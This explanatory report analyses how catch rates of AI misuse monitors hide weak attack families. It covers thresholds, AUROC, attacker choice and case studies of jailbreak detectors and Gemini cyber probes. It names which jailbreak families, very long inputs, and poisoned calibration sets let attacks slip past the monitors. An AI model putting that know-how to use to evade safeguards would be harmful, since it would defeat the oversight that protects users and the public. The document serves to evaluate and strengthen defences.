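# Catch rates of AI safety monitors, broken down by type of attack

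## What a catch rate measures, and what an attacker's choice does to it

Companies that run large AI models use automated monitors to stop people from using the models for harm. A monitor checks what a user sends, what the model writes back, or the model's internal activity, and flags whatever looks harmful. Engineers call monitors classifiers, guard models, detectors or probes, depending on how they work. Some attackers ask directly for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Others use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to give help it would normally refuse.

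Developers usually summarize a monitor's performance by its catch rate, the percentage of harmful inputs it flags. OpenAI reported a catch rate of 98.7% in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. Red-teamers, people whom a company asks to attack its own system, spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor missed 4 of them. OpenAI added that the test did not simulate attackers who try something new after being blocked.

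A catch rate is an average over the harmful inputs a tester collected, but a real attacker can send something else. This matters little if the misses are spread evenly over all kinds of attack, but if most of them fall on one kind, an attacker who settles on that kind will be caught at a much lower rate than the published one.

### From score to flag

Most monitors score how suspicious each input is and flag the input if the score passes a threshold. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case, a classifier that gives each prompt seven scores, one for each category of harm, such as self-harm or nonviolent crime. Each category has its own threshold, 0.5 unless the operator changes it, and a prompt counts as safe if none of its scores passes the threshold for its category.

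A flag may lead to a block, a delay or just a closer look. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and sends those that do to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, classifiers that read the model's internal activity can also pause an answer partway through while another check runs.

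A monitor can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, or one minus the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Measuring the false alarm rate requires harmless inputs, which many test sets lack. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found none in any of the harmful-prompt benchmarks they used, so they set aside 600 harmless prompts of their own.

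Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. *CT0* (2026) tested one fast classifier on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that resemble attacks. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%, which amounts to 132 more attacks caught and 20 more false alarms. A catch rate therefore means little without its false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything catches 100% of attacks.

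Some operators set a monitor's threshold by starting from the false alarm rate they can tolerate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only 5% of them exceed it, or 1% in a stricter version. Others start from the catch rate they want. For the topic classifier in its ChatGPT agent product, OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology-related content. The classifier caught 96.0%, and about a quarter of the conversations it flagged had nothing to do with biology.

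Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. The classifier in *CT0* has an AUROC of 0.966 at both thresholds above, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. A monitor can therefore have a high AUROC and still catch very little at the threshold in use. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with AUROCs above 0.9 on a type of attack that caught almost none of those attacks.

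### The aggregate and its weights

A slice is a subset of inputs with a trait in common, such as a language, a topic or a length. When the trait is the general way in which someone built the attack, the slice is an attack family. Suppose a tester sorts every attack in a test set into exactly one slice. Write p_i for slice i's share of the test set and d_i for the monitor's catch rate on it. The aggregate catch rate D is then a weighted average:

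D = Σ p_i × d_i

Here is an invented monitor with three slices.

| Slice | Share of the test set | Catch rate | Adds to the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 89.1 points |
| B | 8% | 90% | 7.2 points |
| C | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points |
| All | 100% | | 96.5% |

The monitor misses nine out of ten attacks in slice C, yet its aggregate catch rate is 96.5%. Raising the catch rate on C to 99% would raise the aggregate to only 98.3%, and letting it fall to zero would lower the aggregate by only 0.2 percentage points.

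The weights describe the test set, and attacks may arrive in different proportions once the monitor is in use. A tester who collected equal numbers of attacks from A, B and C would report 66.3% for the same monitor.

### An attacker who can choose

An attacker who knows about slice C will send only attacks of that kind, and the monitor will catch 10% of them rather than 96.5%.

In a real population, some attackers will move to C and others won't. If 30% of attackers, drawn proportionally from all three slices, move to C and the rest carry on as before, the aggregate catch rate falls to 0.7 × 96.5% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 70.6%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Each additional 10% of the attacker population that moves lowers the rate by another 8.65 percentage points.

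An attacker who doesn't know which slice is weak is still likely to get an input through by trying each slice once. If the three outcomes are independent, the monitor stops all three attempts with probability 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.10, or about 9%, so at least one input gets through about 91% of the time. This chance is high mainly because of C; with only A and B to try, it would be about 11%. The chance also depends on the number of attempts. An attacker who picks slices at random without repeating gets something through 34% of the time with one attempt, 64% with two and 91% with three.

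OpenAI uses the same logic in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The test covers the model's own refusals, with the monitors switched off. Automated attackers probe the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. If the attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

### What a success is worth, and what a failure costs

So far, we have assumed that all successful attacks count equally and that failed attacks have no consequences for the attacker. Neither assumption is realistic, and both make the attack type with the lowest catch rate look more important than it may be.

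Game theorists have a standard model for this situation. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender spreads limited protection over a set of targets, and an attacker observes the arrangement and then picks one target to hit. Airport police and the US Coast Guard have used such models to plan patrols, and Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose them for AI oversight. Each target in the game has its own payoffs, so the attacker does not simply go for the least protected one. Carried over to monitors, with v_i for what a success in slice i is worth to the attacker, the attacker prefers the slice with the largest

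v_i × (1 − d_i)

If a success is worth 1 in every slice, the three slices are worth 0.01, 0.10 and 0.90 per attempt, so C is the best choice. But suppose the attacks in C distort the request so badly that the model's answer is a tenth as useful. C is then worth 0.09 per attempt, and B is the better choice at 0.10. An attacker who chooses B faces a catch rate of 90%, which is neither the aggregate rate nor the rate for the worst slice.

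v_i can be low because an attack works for only a few topics or leaves the model too impaired to be much help. When OpenAI's outside testers for Astra judge how serious a jailbreak is, they check how much forbidden content it unlocks, and then how much ability the model loses under it. A universal jailbreak, one technique that works for most or all of a set of harmful requests, has a high v_i almost by definition.

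An attacker can also lose something when an attempt fails. OpenAI tells developers that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels will get an error and a warning email, and will lose access to the model if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user permanently. If c is the attacker's loss from a blocked attempt, in accounts or time, then an attempt is worth making only when v_i × (1 − d_i) is larger than c × d_i.

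The number of blocked attempts per success is d_i / (1 − d_i). That is 99 blocks per success in slice A, nine in B, and about one block for every nine successes in C. The ratio matters because one answer is rarely enough for serious harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that laborious. An attacker who needs ten useful answers would be blocked about 990 times in A and 90 times in B, more than enough to lose an account many times over, but only about once in C.

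So bans do little to protect a weak slice that attackers already know about. If anything, they push attackers towards it, since every other slice becomes riskier to use. Bans do help against an attacker who is still searching. If one block closes the account and a new account is hard to get, the ignorant attacker above stays at 34% rather than reaching 91%. If new accounts are easy to get, the ban changes very little, which is why OpenAI asks developers to keep blocked users from signing up again.

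Speed of repair matters in a similar way. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who both search for software flaws. If the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate exceeds a threshold, the attacker does best not to search at all. The threshold is higher when a successful attack is worth more and lower when attacking takes more resources. Although the model is about software, the same reasoning applies to monitors. A weak slice that the developer fixes within a day is worth much less to an attacker than one that stays weak for months.

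*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) almost entirely replaces catch rates with a measure of how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Red-teamers receive a set of harmful requests and may attack in any order and by any means. The developer records how many requests they fulfil and how many hours they spend. A separate team works out how long it takes to get back in after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total. The developer compares the result with estimates of how long a novice would be willing to keep trying. This measure accounts for the attacker's choice, because a red-teamer who finds an easy way in will use it. However, the testing is slow and expensive, and its results depend on how good the red-teamers are.

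The worst-slice catch rate, the lowest among the slices that a tester reports, takes none of that effort. It is the right guide only when attackers can easily use the attacks in that slice and those attacks still get them what they want. If either condition fails, it overstates the danger, sometimes by a lot.

### The case for a single number

The aggregate catch rate has several advantages, most obviously precision. If the invented test set holds 1,000 attacks, the sampling error on the 96.5% is about one percentage point either way. Slice C holds only 20 attacks, of which the monitor caught 2, so a 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 1% to 32%. The more finely a tester cuts the data, the more the lowest figure reflects bad luck. If a monitor truly catches 90% of every type of attack and a tester splits its results into fifty slices of 20 attacks, there is about a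 90% chance that the lowest slice will show a catch rate of 75% or below.

Two monitors with the same test set and false alarm rate are also easier to rank by their aggregate catch rates than by their slice results. Each is often better on some slices, so somebody has to decide which slices count for more. Reporting by slice allows cherry-picking, because a company can choose which slices to show or draw their boundaries after seeing the results, whereas the aggregate covers every attack in the set. Whoever assembles the test set can still skew the aggregate, because the mix of attacks sets the weights, but this is harder with a public set that predates the monitor.

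Most attackers may not adapt at all, as writers on ordinary cybercrime have argued for years. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that most internet users get through the year unharmed, despite the weak links in their security, because criminals who attack in bulk need a profit on average, and many attacks that would work on a particular victim cost too much to find and repeat across millions. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that guarding against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings but entirely wrong for mass, money-driven crime. Much misuse of AI models probably resembles mass crime, in that people type a harmful request in the most obvious way and give up when it fails. For such misuse, the aggregate catch rate is the correct measure, provided its weights match real traffic.

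The argument is weaker where a few people can do most of the damage. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi et al., 2015) separates general attackers from dedicated ones, who pick a particular target and will work to find a new way in. Dedicated attackers launch relatively few attacks, so they barely affect an average over attacks, but they can greatly change an average over harm. Suppose that 1% of attackers move to slice C and would cause half of all the harm. The monitor still catches 95.6% of attackers, but it stops only about 53% of the harm.

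## Twelve kinds of jailbreak against four detectors

Real monitors can have a slice as weak as the invented slice C. In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues tested published jailbreaks against four detectors that read a model's internal activity. On one of the models, there was one kind of attack that each of the four detectors caught less than 1% of the time.

The test covers twelve attack families: two kinds of suffix attack, translation into Zulu, evolved templates, split-up requests, jailbreaks collected online, two kinds of rewriting by an attacking model, a mixed set from the JailJudge benchmark, and persuasive rewording by each of three models. The attacks target Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, open chat models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters each.

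The study looks most closely at MTK, a detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK keeps a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks. When a new prompt arrives, MTK ranks the reference prompts at each layer of the model by how closely the internal activity they produce resembles that produced by the new prompt. It then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours at every layer, whereas a jailbreak tends to drift between the two groups. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts then scores how unusual the sequence of average ranks is.

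The other three are simpler. GradSafe computes a prompt's gradients, which are the changes that training on the prompt would make to the model's weights, and compares them with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how far the model's internal state points towards a refusal. The linear probe is a basic classifier trained on the internal activity that MTK's 1,600 reference prompts produce at one layer. As a baseline, Tehabsim and colleagues added a detector that uses only the text and measures its perplexity, or how improbable the words are according to a language model.

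Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate on Llama-2. That figure covers a single attack family and uses a threshold they set on curated prompts.

### Setting a threshold on harmless prompts

To allow a false alarm rate of α, the operator scores a batch of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With 200 prompts and an allowed rate of 5%, the threshold is just below the ten highest scores. If new harmless prompts resemble the old ones, about 5% of them will also score above it. This calculation uses no attacks, so the operator learns the catch rate only after setting the threshold.

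A threshold set from a small batch of harmless prompts is unreliable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum batch size. Suppose the operator chooses the strictest threshold the data allow, which is the highest score in the batch. With n prompts in the batch, the chance that more than 5% of all harmless prompts would still score above the threshold is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless prompts, the same calculation requires 299 prompts.

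The kind of prompt used to set a threshold matters even more than the number of prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. With these thresholds, MTK had false alarm rates of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model, on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. Chance could explain a rate of only up to about 9% with so few prompts. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the Dolly thresholds exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The Dolly thresholds were too low because its tidy instructions get lower scores than what people type into chatbots. For MTK and the linear probe, Dolly's scores are probably also lower because it supplied some of the harmless reference prompts.

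These loose thresholds inflated the catch rates. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families, but it also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. After the researchers reset the threshold on ToxicChat, MTK flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts and caught 57.0% of attacks. In the family behind the original 95% figure, the catch rate fell from 92.9% to 42.9%, although that family has only 42 prompts on Llama-2.

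Using real prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because one service's users differ from another's. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of WildChat prompts, but the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS, another large collection of real conversations. Thresholds strict enough for LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts, which probably means more missed attacks there. Gao found a similar problem within a single benchmark for AI agents, where two monitors with thresholds meant for a 10% false alarm rate reached 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks.

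A threshold can also go wrong while the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed and replaced the underlying model with a newer version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but more of the harmless prompts score above the old threshold.

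The remedy, which takes little work, is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and take the quantile again. This depends on the stored set being clean. When Shire and Kim planted high-scoring harmful prompts in a set of 1,000, ten were enough to cut the catch rate to 1.7% or less. A 1% budget puts the threshold just below the ten highest scores, which all belonged to the planted prompts.

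### High AUROC, no catches

With thresholds reset on ToxicChat, most detectors did worst against SAA, one of the two kinds of suffix attack, when tested on Llama-3.

| Detector | Mean catch rate, 5% budget | Mean catch rate, 1% budget | AUROC on SAA | SAA caught, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Linear probe | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.586 | 0.0% |
| GradSafe | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.832 | 0.8% |
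| HiddenDetect | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.090 | 0.0% |
| Perplexity (text only) | 23.3% | 16.0% | 1.000 | 100.0% |

(GradSafe and HiddenDetect are adaptations here, so the table is a poor guide to how the original tools compare.)

On average, MTK caught about 81% of the prompts in each of the other eleven families, but it caught only one of the 500 SAA prompts. Those 500 prompts all contain the same harmful request, so the result might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new SAA prompts, each with a different request, and MTK caught 0.7% of them. When they removed the suffix, it caught 96.9%, so the suffix, rather than the requests, caused the misses.

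MTK can have an AUROC of 0.918 on attacks it almost never catches because an attack can outscore most harmless prompts and still fall below the threshold, which only the top 5% of harmless prompts exceed. For example, if every attack outscored exactly 91.8% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.918, but MTK would catch no attacks.

In general, a detector can miss an entire family at a budget of α as long as its AUROC on that family is no higher than 1 − α. Above that level, some catches are guaranteed. A missed attack outscores at most a share 1 − α of harmless prompts, and a caught one can outscore all of them. AUROC is the average of these shares over the family's attacks. With d for the catch rate, it is therefore at most d + (1 − d)(1 − α), which rearranges to

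d ≥ (AUROC − (1 − α)) / α

On Mistral, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.981. If the threshold meets its budget exactly, this AUROC guarantees a catch rate of at least 62% at a 5% budget but no minimum at 1%. MTK caught 100% of SAA attacks at the 5% budget and 0.2% at the 1% budget.

On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts with a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% with a false alarm rate of 7.6%. The difference is eleven false alarms on the 500 harmless test prompts. Nearly all the attacks scored just below the threshold. The researchers set the threshold on about 1,000 prompts, and another sample of that size could easily shift the false alarm rate by a percentage point, enough to change the 11.4% a great deal. The miss on Llama-3 is much more stable.

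This fragility is a reason not to rely on the catch rate at a single false alarm rate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider that measure too noisy, and ordinary AUROC unreliable where false alarms must be rare. Instead, they plot the catch rate against the false alarm rate, with the false alarm rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, and take the area under the curve. By a rough calculation, MTK would score about 0.1 out of 1 on this measure for SAA on Llama-2, compared with an ordinary AUROC of 0.942. The measure shows the weakness without depending on a single threshold, but an operator still needs the catch rate at the threshold in use.

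MTK has a threshold failure with SAA on the two Llama models. The attacks score higher than most harmless prompts, but not enough of them to be flagged. Allowing slightly more false alarms may fix such a failure, as it would on Llama-2. HiddenDetect has a ranking failure on Llama-3, where its AUROC of 0.090 means it usually scores SAA prompts lower than harmless ones. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would cause too many false alarms, so the detector needs different information.

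The text-only baseline was the only detector in the table that stopped SAA. It caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, even at the 1% budget. But its mean catch rate over the twelve families never exceeded 25.2%, so an operator who chose a detector by its mean would reject it.

In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a catch rate below 20% at the 5% budget. Nine of these pairings remain without SAA, mostly because of Zulu. The families a detector is weak against also depend on the model. MTK caught 95.6% of the evolved templates on Llama-3 but 10.8% on Mistral, so a breakdown for one model is a poor guide to another.

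### A stricter budget

Even a 5% false alarm rate means a lot of false alarms. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, a monitor with that rate would flag about 50,000 harmless prompts every day. At 1%, it would flag about 10,000.

The detectors caught many fewer attacks under the stricter 1% budget, where no internal detector had a mean catch rate above 41.6% on any model. Almost all SAA attacks got through. The detector caught none of them in 13 of the 16 pairings, and the highest catch rate was 9.8%.

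The budget can also change which detector is better. On Llama-3, MTK beats the linear probe on mean AUROC, 0.962 to 0.938, and on mean catch rate at the 5% budget. But at the 1% budget, the probe catches more than twice as much as MTK, so choosing by AUROC would mean using the worse detector at that budget.

### Repairing the weak family

If a detector misses a family of jailbreaks because its reference bank contains nothing similar, adding examples should help. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts, none of which appeared in the test, then retrained the anomaly detector and reset the threshold for a 5% budget. As a control, they replaced the same 200 prompts with other ordinary harmful ones. The figures below are averages over three reference banks, so the starting points differ slightly from those above.

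| Model | SAA before | SAA after repair | Other eleven before | Other eleven, control | Other eleven after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the repair closed the gap completely but lowered catch rates for the other families by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The control caused no such loss, so the new SAA examples must have caused it. Changing the bank changes the ranks of every prompt, including the harmless ones that determine the threshold. On Llama-2, the control lowered catch rates about as much as the repair did, so that loss can't be attributed to the SAA examples.

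The repair on Llama-3 raised the mean catch rate over all twelve families from about 72% to 75%, but that mean assumes SAA makes up a twelfth of all attacks. The repair raises the catch rate by 99.8 points on SAA and lowers it by 5.8 points on the rest, so it catches more attacks overall only if SAA makes up more than about 5.5% of them. An operator who sees SAA less often than that would catch fewer attacks today with the repair. It may still be sensible, because attackers who learn of the gap will use SAA more.

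On Mistral, the repair made detection worse nearly everywhere. It lowered the catch rate on SAA itself and cut the mean for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A difference in MTK's neighbour counts may help explain this. SAA prompts have more harmful neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts do on Mistral, but fewer on the other three models. Whether this caused the damage is unclear.

Even a random change to the bank of reference prompts can change which attacks a detector misses. With the test prompts held fixed, MTK's catch rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random draw of reference prompts. The researchers also repeated the evaluation with about 50 random seeds per model. In every run, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a catch rate below 20%. The seeds in MTK's released code gave the highest or second-highest mean AUROC on every model, so a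 single published run can be unusually good.

Other repairs have had mixed results. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes meant to detect instructions an attacker has hidden in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads. They added harmless examples to the training data that closely resemble attacks. In applications that were new to the probes, the median false alarm rate on such look-alikes fell from 94% to 10%. The catch rate for attacks in plain text also fell, from 95% to 58%, even though AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Much of that loss occurred because the retrained probes give lower scores overall, while the threshold stayed at the default of 0.5. At matched false alarm rates, the retrained probes caught clearly more attacks on two of the six models, with no clear gain on the others.

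Results from the security company Sangfor are more encouraging. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained the company's guard model six times, each time for a new threat that had got past it. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. For one kind of political misinformation, F1 rose from 21.6 to 99.0 in the second round and was 99.1 after the sixth. For each of the five earlier threats, F1 stayed within a point of the score it first reached after retraining.

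Sangfor's method differs from the MTK repair in two ways that probably matter. Each round trains a fresh model on the new examples and those retained from every earlier round, so the new examples don't displace the old ones. A new version also goes straight into use only if its F1 on each earlier threat has dropped by no more than five points, because an overall average could hide a larger drop on a single threat. The method failed on one of 15 threats, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff had to take over.

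### Public attacks and old models

In the main study, Tehabsim and colleagues submitted published jailbreaks without tuning them against any detector. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks from one family that they had optimized to evade each detector. MTK caught 76% of these attacks on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, while four competing detectors each caught at most 28%.

But on the same two models, MTK caught only 11.4% and 2.6% of the off-the-shelf SAA prompts. An attacker apparently did better by switching to another family than by optimizing carefully within one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues used the looser Dolly threshold, at which MTK would also have caught SAA on Llama-2. Still, a detector's robustness to an adaptive attack from one family is weak evidence that it will catch attacks from other families.

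A prompt that a detector misses can still fail as an attack. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 contained help that someone could act on. If most SAA prompts produce as little usable help, then v_i, the value of a success to the attacker, is low for this family, and the gap matters less than the 0.2% catch rate suggests.

The models are old, and the detectors were trained on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. A company that trains its monitor on known jailbreaks should do better on these twelve families. But the gap between AUROC and catch rate also appears in other settings. Gao tested a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions an attacker has planted in its data. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.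 That sample is small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. On a larger benchmark of high-stakes prompts, another monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64.2% at the same budget.

The mean of 74.2% on Llama-3 depends on how the attack families are weighted. Each family counts for a twelfth, whether it has 500 prompts or 19. In the smallest family, MTK caught 13 of 19 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 85%. Persuasive rewording counts three times because three models wrote the prompts. Counting it once would raise the mean to 76.9%, and giving every prompt equal weight would make it 74.9%. All three weightings are reasonable, and their means differ by less than three percentage points. The catch rate would fall much further, to 0.2%, if an attacker sent only SAA prompts.

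## Google's misuse probes for Gemini: nine error rates and one score

The three ways of averaging MTK's catch rates gave nearly the same result, but weights matter far more when one score combines misses with false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used such a score to compare sixteen classifiers that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. One classifier missed 88% of the attacks in very long inputs but still scored better than seven of the others.

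### What a probe reads

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe, such as the linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Google's probes use activations from a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they classify only what the user sends.

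Google DeepMind wanted a probe because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop jailbreaks, and having a second, equally capable language model check every prompt could double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model check.

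Cyber misuse is hard for any monitor to detect because a request for help with an attack can look much like a security engineer's question or an ordinary coding task. A monitor that flags too readily disrupts a lot of legitimate work.

### Nine slices

The researchers tested each classifier on four slices of harmless inputs and five slices of attacks. The last column shows the errors of the plain attention probe, an existing design.

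| Slice | Error counted | In the training data? | Plain attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | Yes | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long inputs | False alarms | No | 0.0% |
| Short, harmless security questions | False alarms | Yes | 10.07% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | False alarms | Yes | 3.28% |
| Short attacks | Misses | Yes | 9.98% |
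| Attacks over several turns | Misses | Yes | 35.91% |
| Attacks in very long inputs | Misses | No | 87.88% |
| Short attacks altered with published jailbreaks | Misses | No | 2.40% |
| Short attacks reworded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Misses | No | 43.39% |

The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, whereas the harmless long inputs average more than 900,000, mostly ordinary code. The researchers removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, leaving 436, enough to estimate a miss rate of 88% to within about four percentage points. Other subsets are much smaller. The error rates for harmless security conversations are all consistent with a set of 61, so the probe's 3.28% would be two conversations.

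For the reworded attacks, an automated judge checked that the model's answer was actually harmful. Misses on these attacks are therefore more worrying than misses on the SAA prompts, few of which may have produced usable help. The researchers first tried a more elaborate attacker that used feedback to revise its wording over several turns. It did no better than repeating the first step, so they kept the simple version.

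The researchers chose the threshold that gave each probe its best weighted score on separate validation data. These data came from only two of the nine slices, ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so errors on long inputs did not affect the threshold.

### How nine errors become one score

The score sorts the nine errors into three classes and averages the errors within each. F is the average false alarm rate on the two slices of ordinary traffic, M is the average miss rate on the five attack slices, and S is the average false alarm rate on the two slices of harmless security questions. A lower score is better:

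Score = (50 × F + 5 × M + 2 × S) / 57

For the plain attention probe, this gives

(50 × 0.15 + 5 × 35.91 + 2 × 6.68) / 57 ≈ 3.5%

which matches the published 3.53%. The formula in the paper appears to give every slice its own weight of 50, 5 or 2, with no averaging within classes. Under that reading, the probe would score 7.3% and drop from ninth place to twelfth. But averaging within classes reproduces all sixteen published scores. It also works in an appendix that gives misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, where the calculation yields 0.93% for the same probe and the published figure is 0.94%.

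Because the score averages within classes, each slice of ordinary traffic has a weight of 25/57, and each of the other seven slices has a weight of 1/57. The plain attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks, but this added only about 1.5 points (87.88 / 57) to its score. Missing every attack in a slice would add about 1.75 points (100 / 57).

One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary long inputs worsens a monitor's score as much as 25 percentage points of misses on long attacks. A monitor that never flagged long inputs would therefore score better than one that caught every long attack but flagged more than 4% of harmless long inputs. Five of the thirteen probes flagged more than 4%. One of them caught every long attack, flagged 6.53% of harmless long inputs and scored 4.50%. Switching it off for long inputs would have improved its score to about 3.4%. The plain attention probe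 was nearly inactive on long inputs, flagging none of the harmless ones and only 12% of the harmful ones.

### The reasons for the weights

Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are very rare in real traffic. They want the monitor to flag almost no ordinary prompts but accept occasional false alarms on security questions.

Whether weights of 50 to 5 are reasonable depends on how rare attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms on ordinary prompts. If one in 100,000 is an attack, one miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. An operator could defend either ratio, given how much harm a cyberattack can do and how many people use Gemini.

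The averaging inside M is harder to defend because it assumes that a fifth of attacks come in very long inputs, and that this share will stay the same regardless of which attacks the monitor misses. If every attacker moved to very long inputs, M for the plain attention probe would rise from 35.91% to 87.88%, and the probe's score would rise from 3.5% to 8.1%.

The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1, which placed the plain attention probe third out of fifteen classifiers, tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the probe missed 92.21% of long attacks. They raised the weight to 5 because miss rates were generally extremely high. That helped, but the weight applies to all attacks, so it does little to single out a monitor that fails on one type. With the new weight, the plain attention probe still scored better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which missed 55.41% of long attacks.

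### Why long inputs cause misses

A probe computes a value for every token and combines these values into one score. The plain attention probe takes a weighted average, giving larger weights to tokens that seem relevant. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, and the probe gives each of them 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request then gets 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 10% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where the harmless text largely determines the score. A linear probe that weights all tokens equally does even worse, and the one in this study missed 99.13% of long attacks.

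The researchers' first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. The probe has several heads that each score every token differently, and MultiMax adds up each head's highest score. Harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful request, but every extra token is another chance of a high score by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the false alarm rate would be 0.1% for a 1,000-token input and 59% for a 900,000-token input. In practice, an attention probe that the researchers trained in the usual way and tested with MultiMax missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of harmless long inputs.

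The probe Google selected for further work takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Text outside that window can't dilute the result, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger the probe. This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long inputs, although its training data contained no long inputs.

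AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, produced a similar design. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and selected one that also takes maximums over tokens. That probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long inputs. The comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve, because its search used results on some long inputs as feedback.

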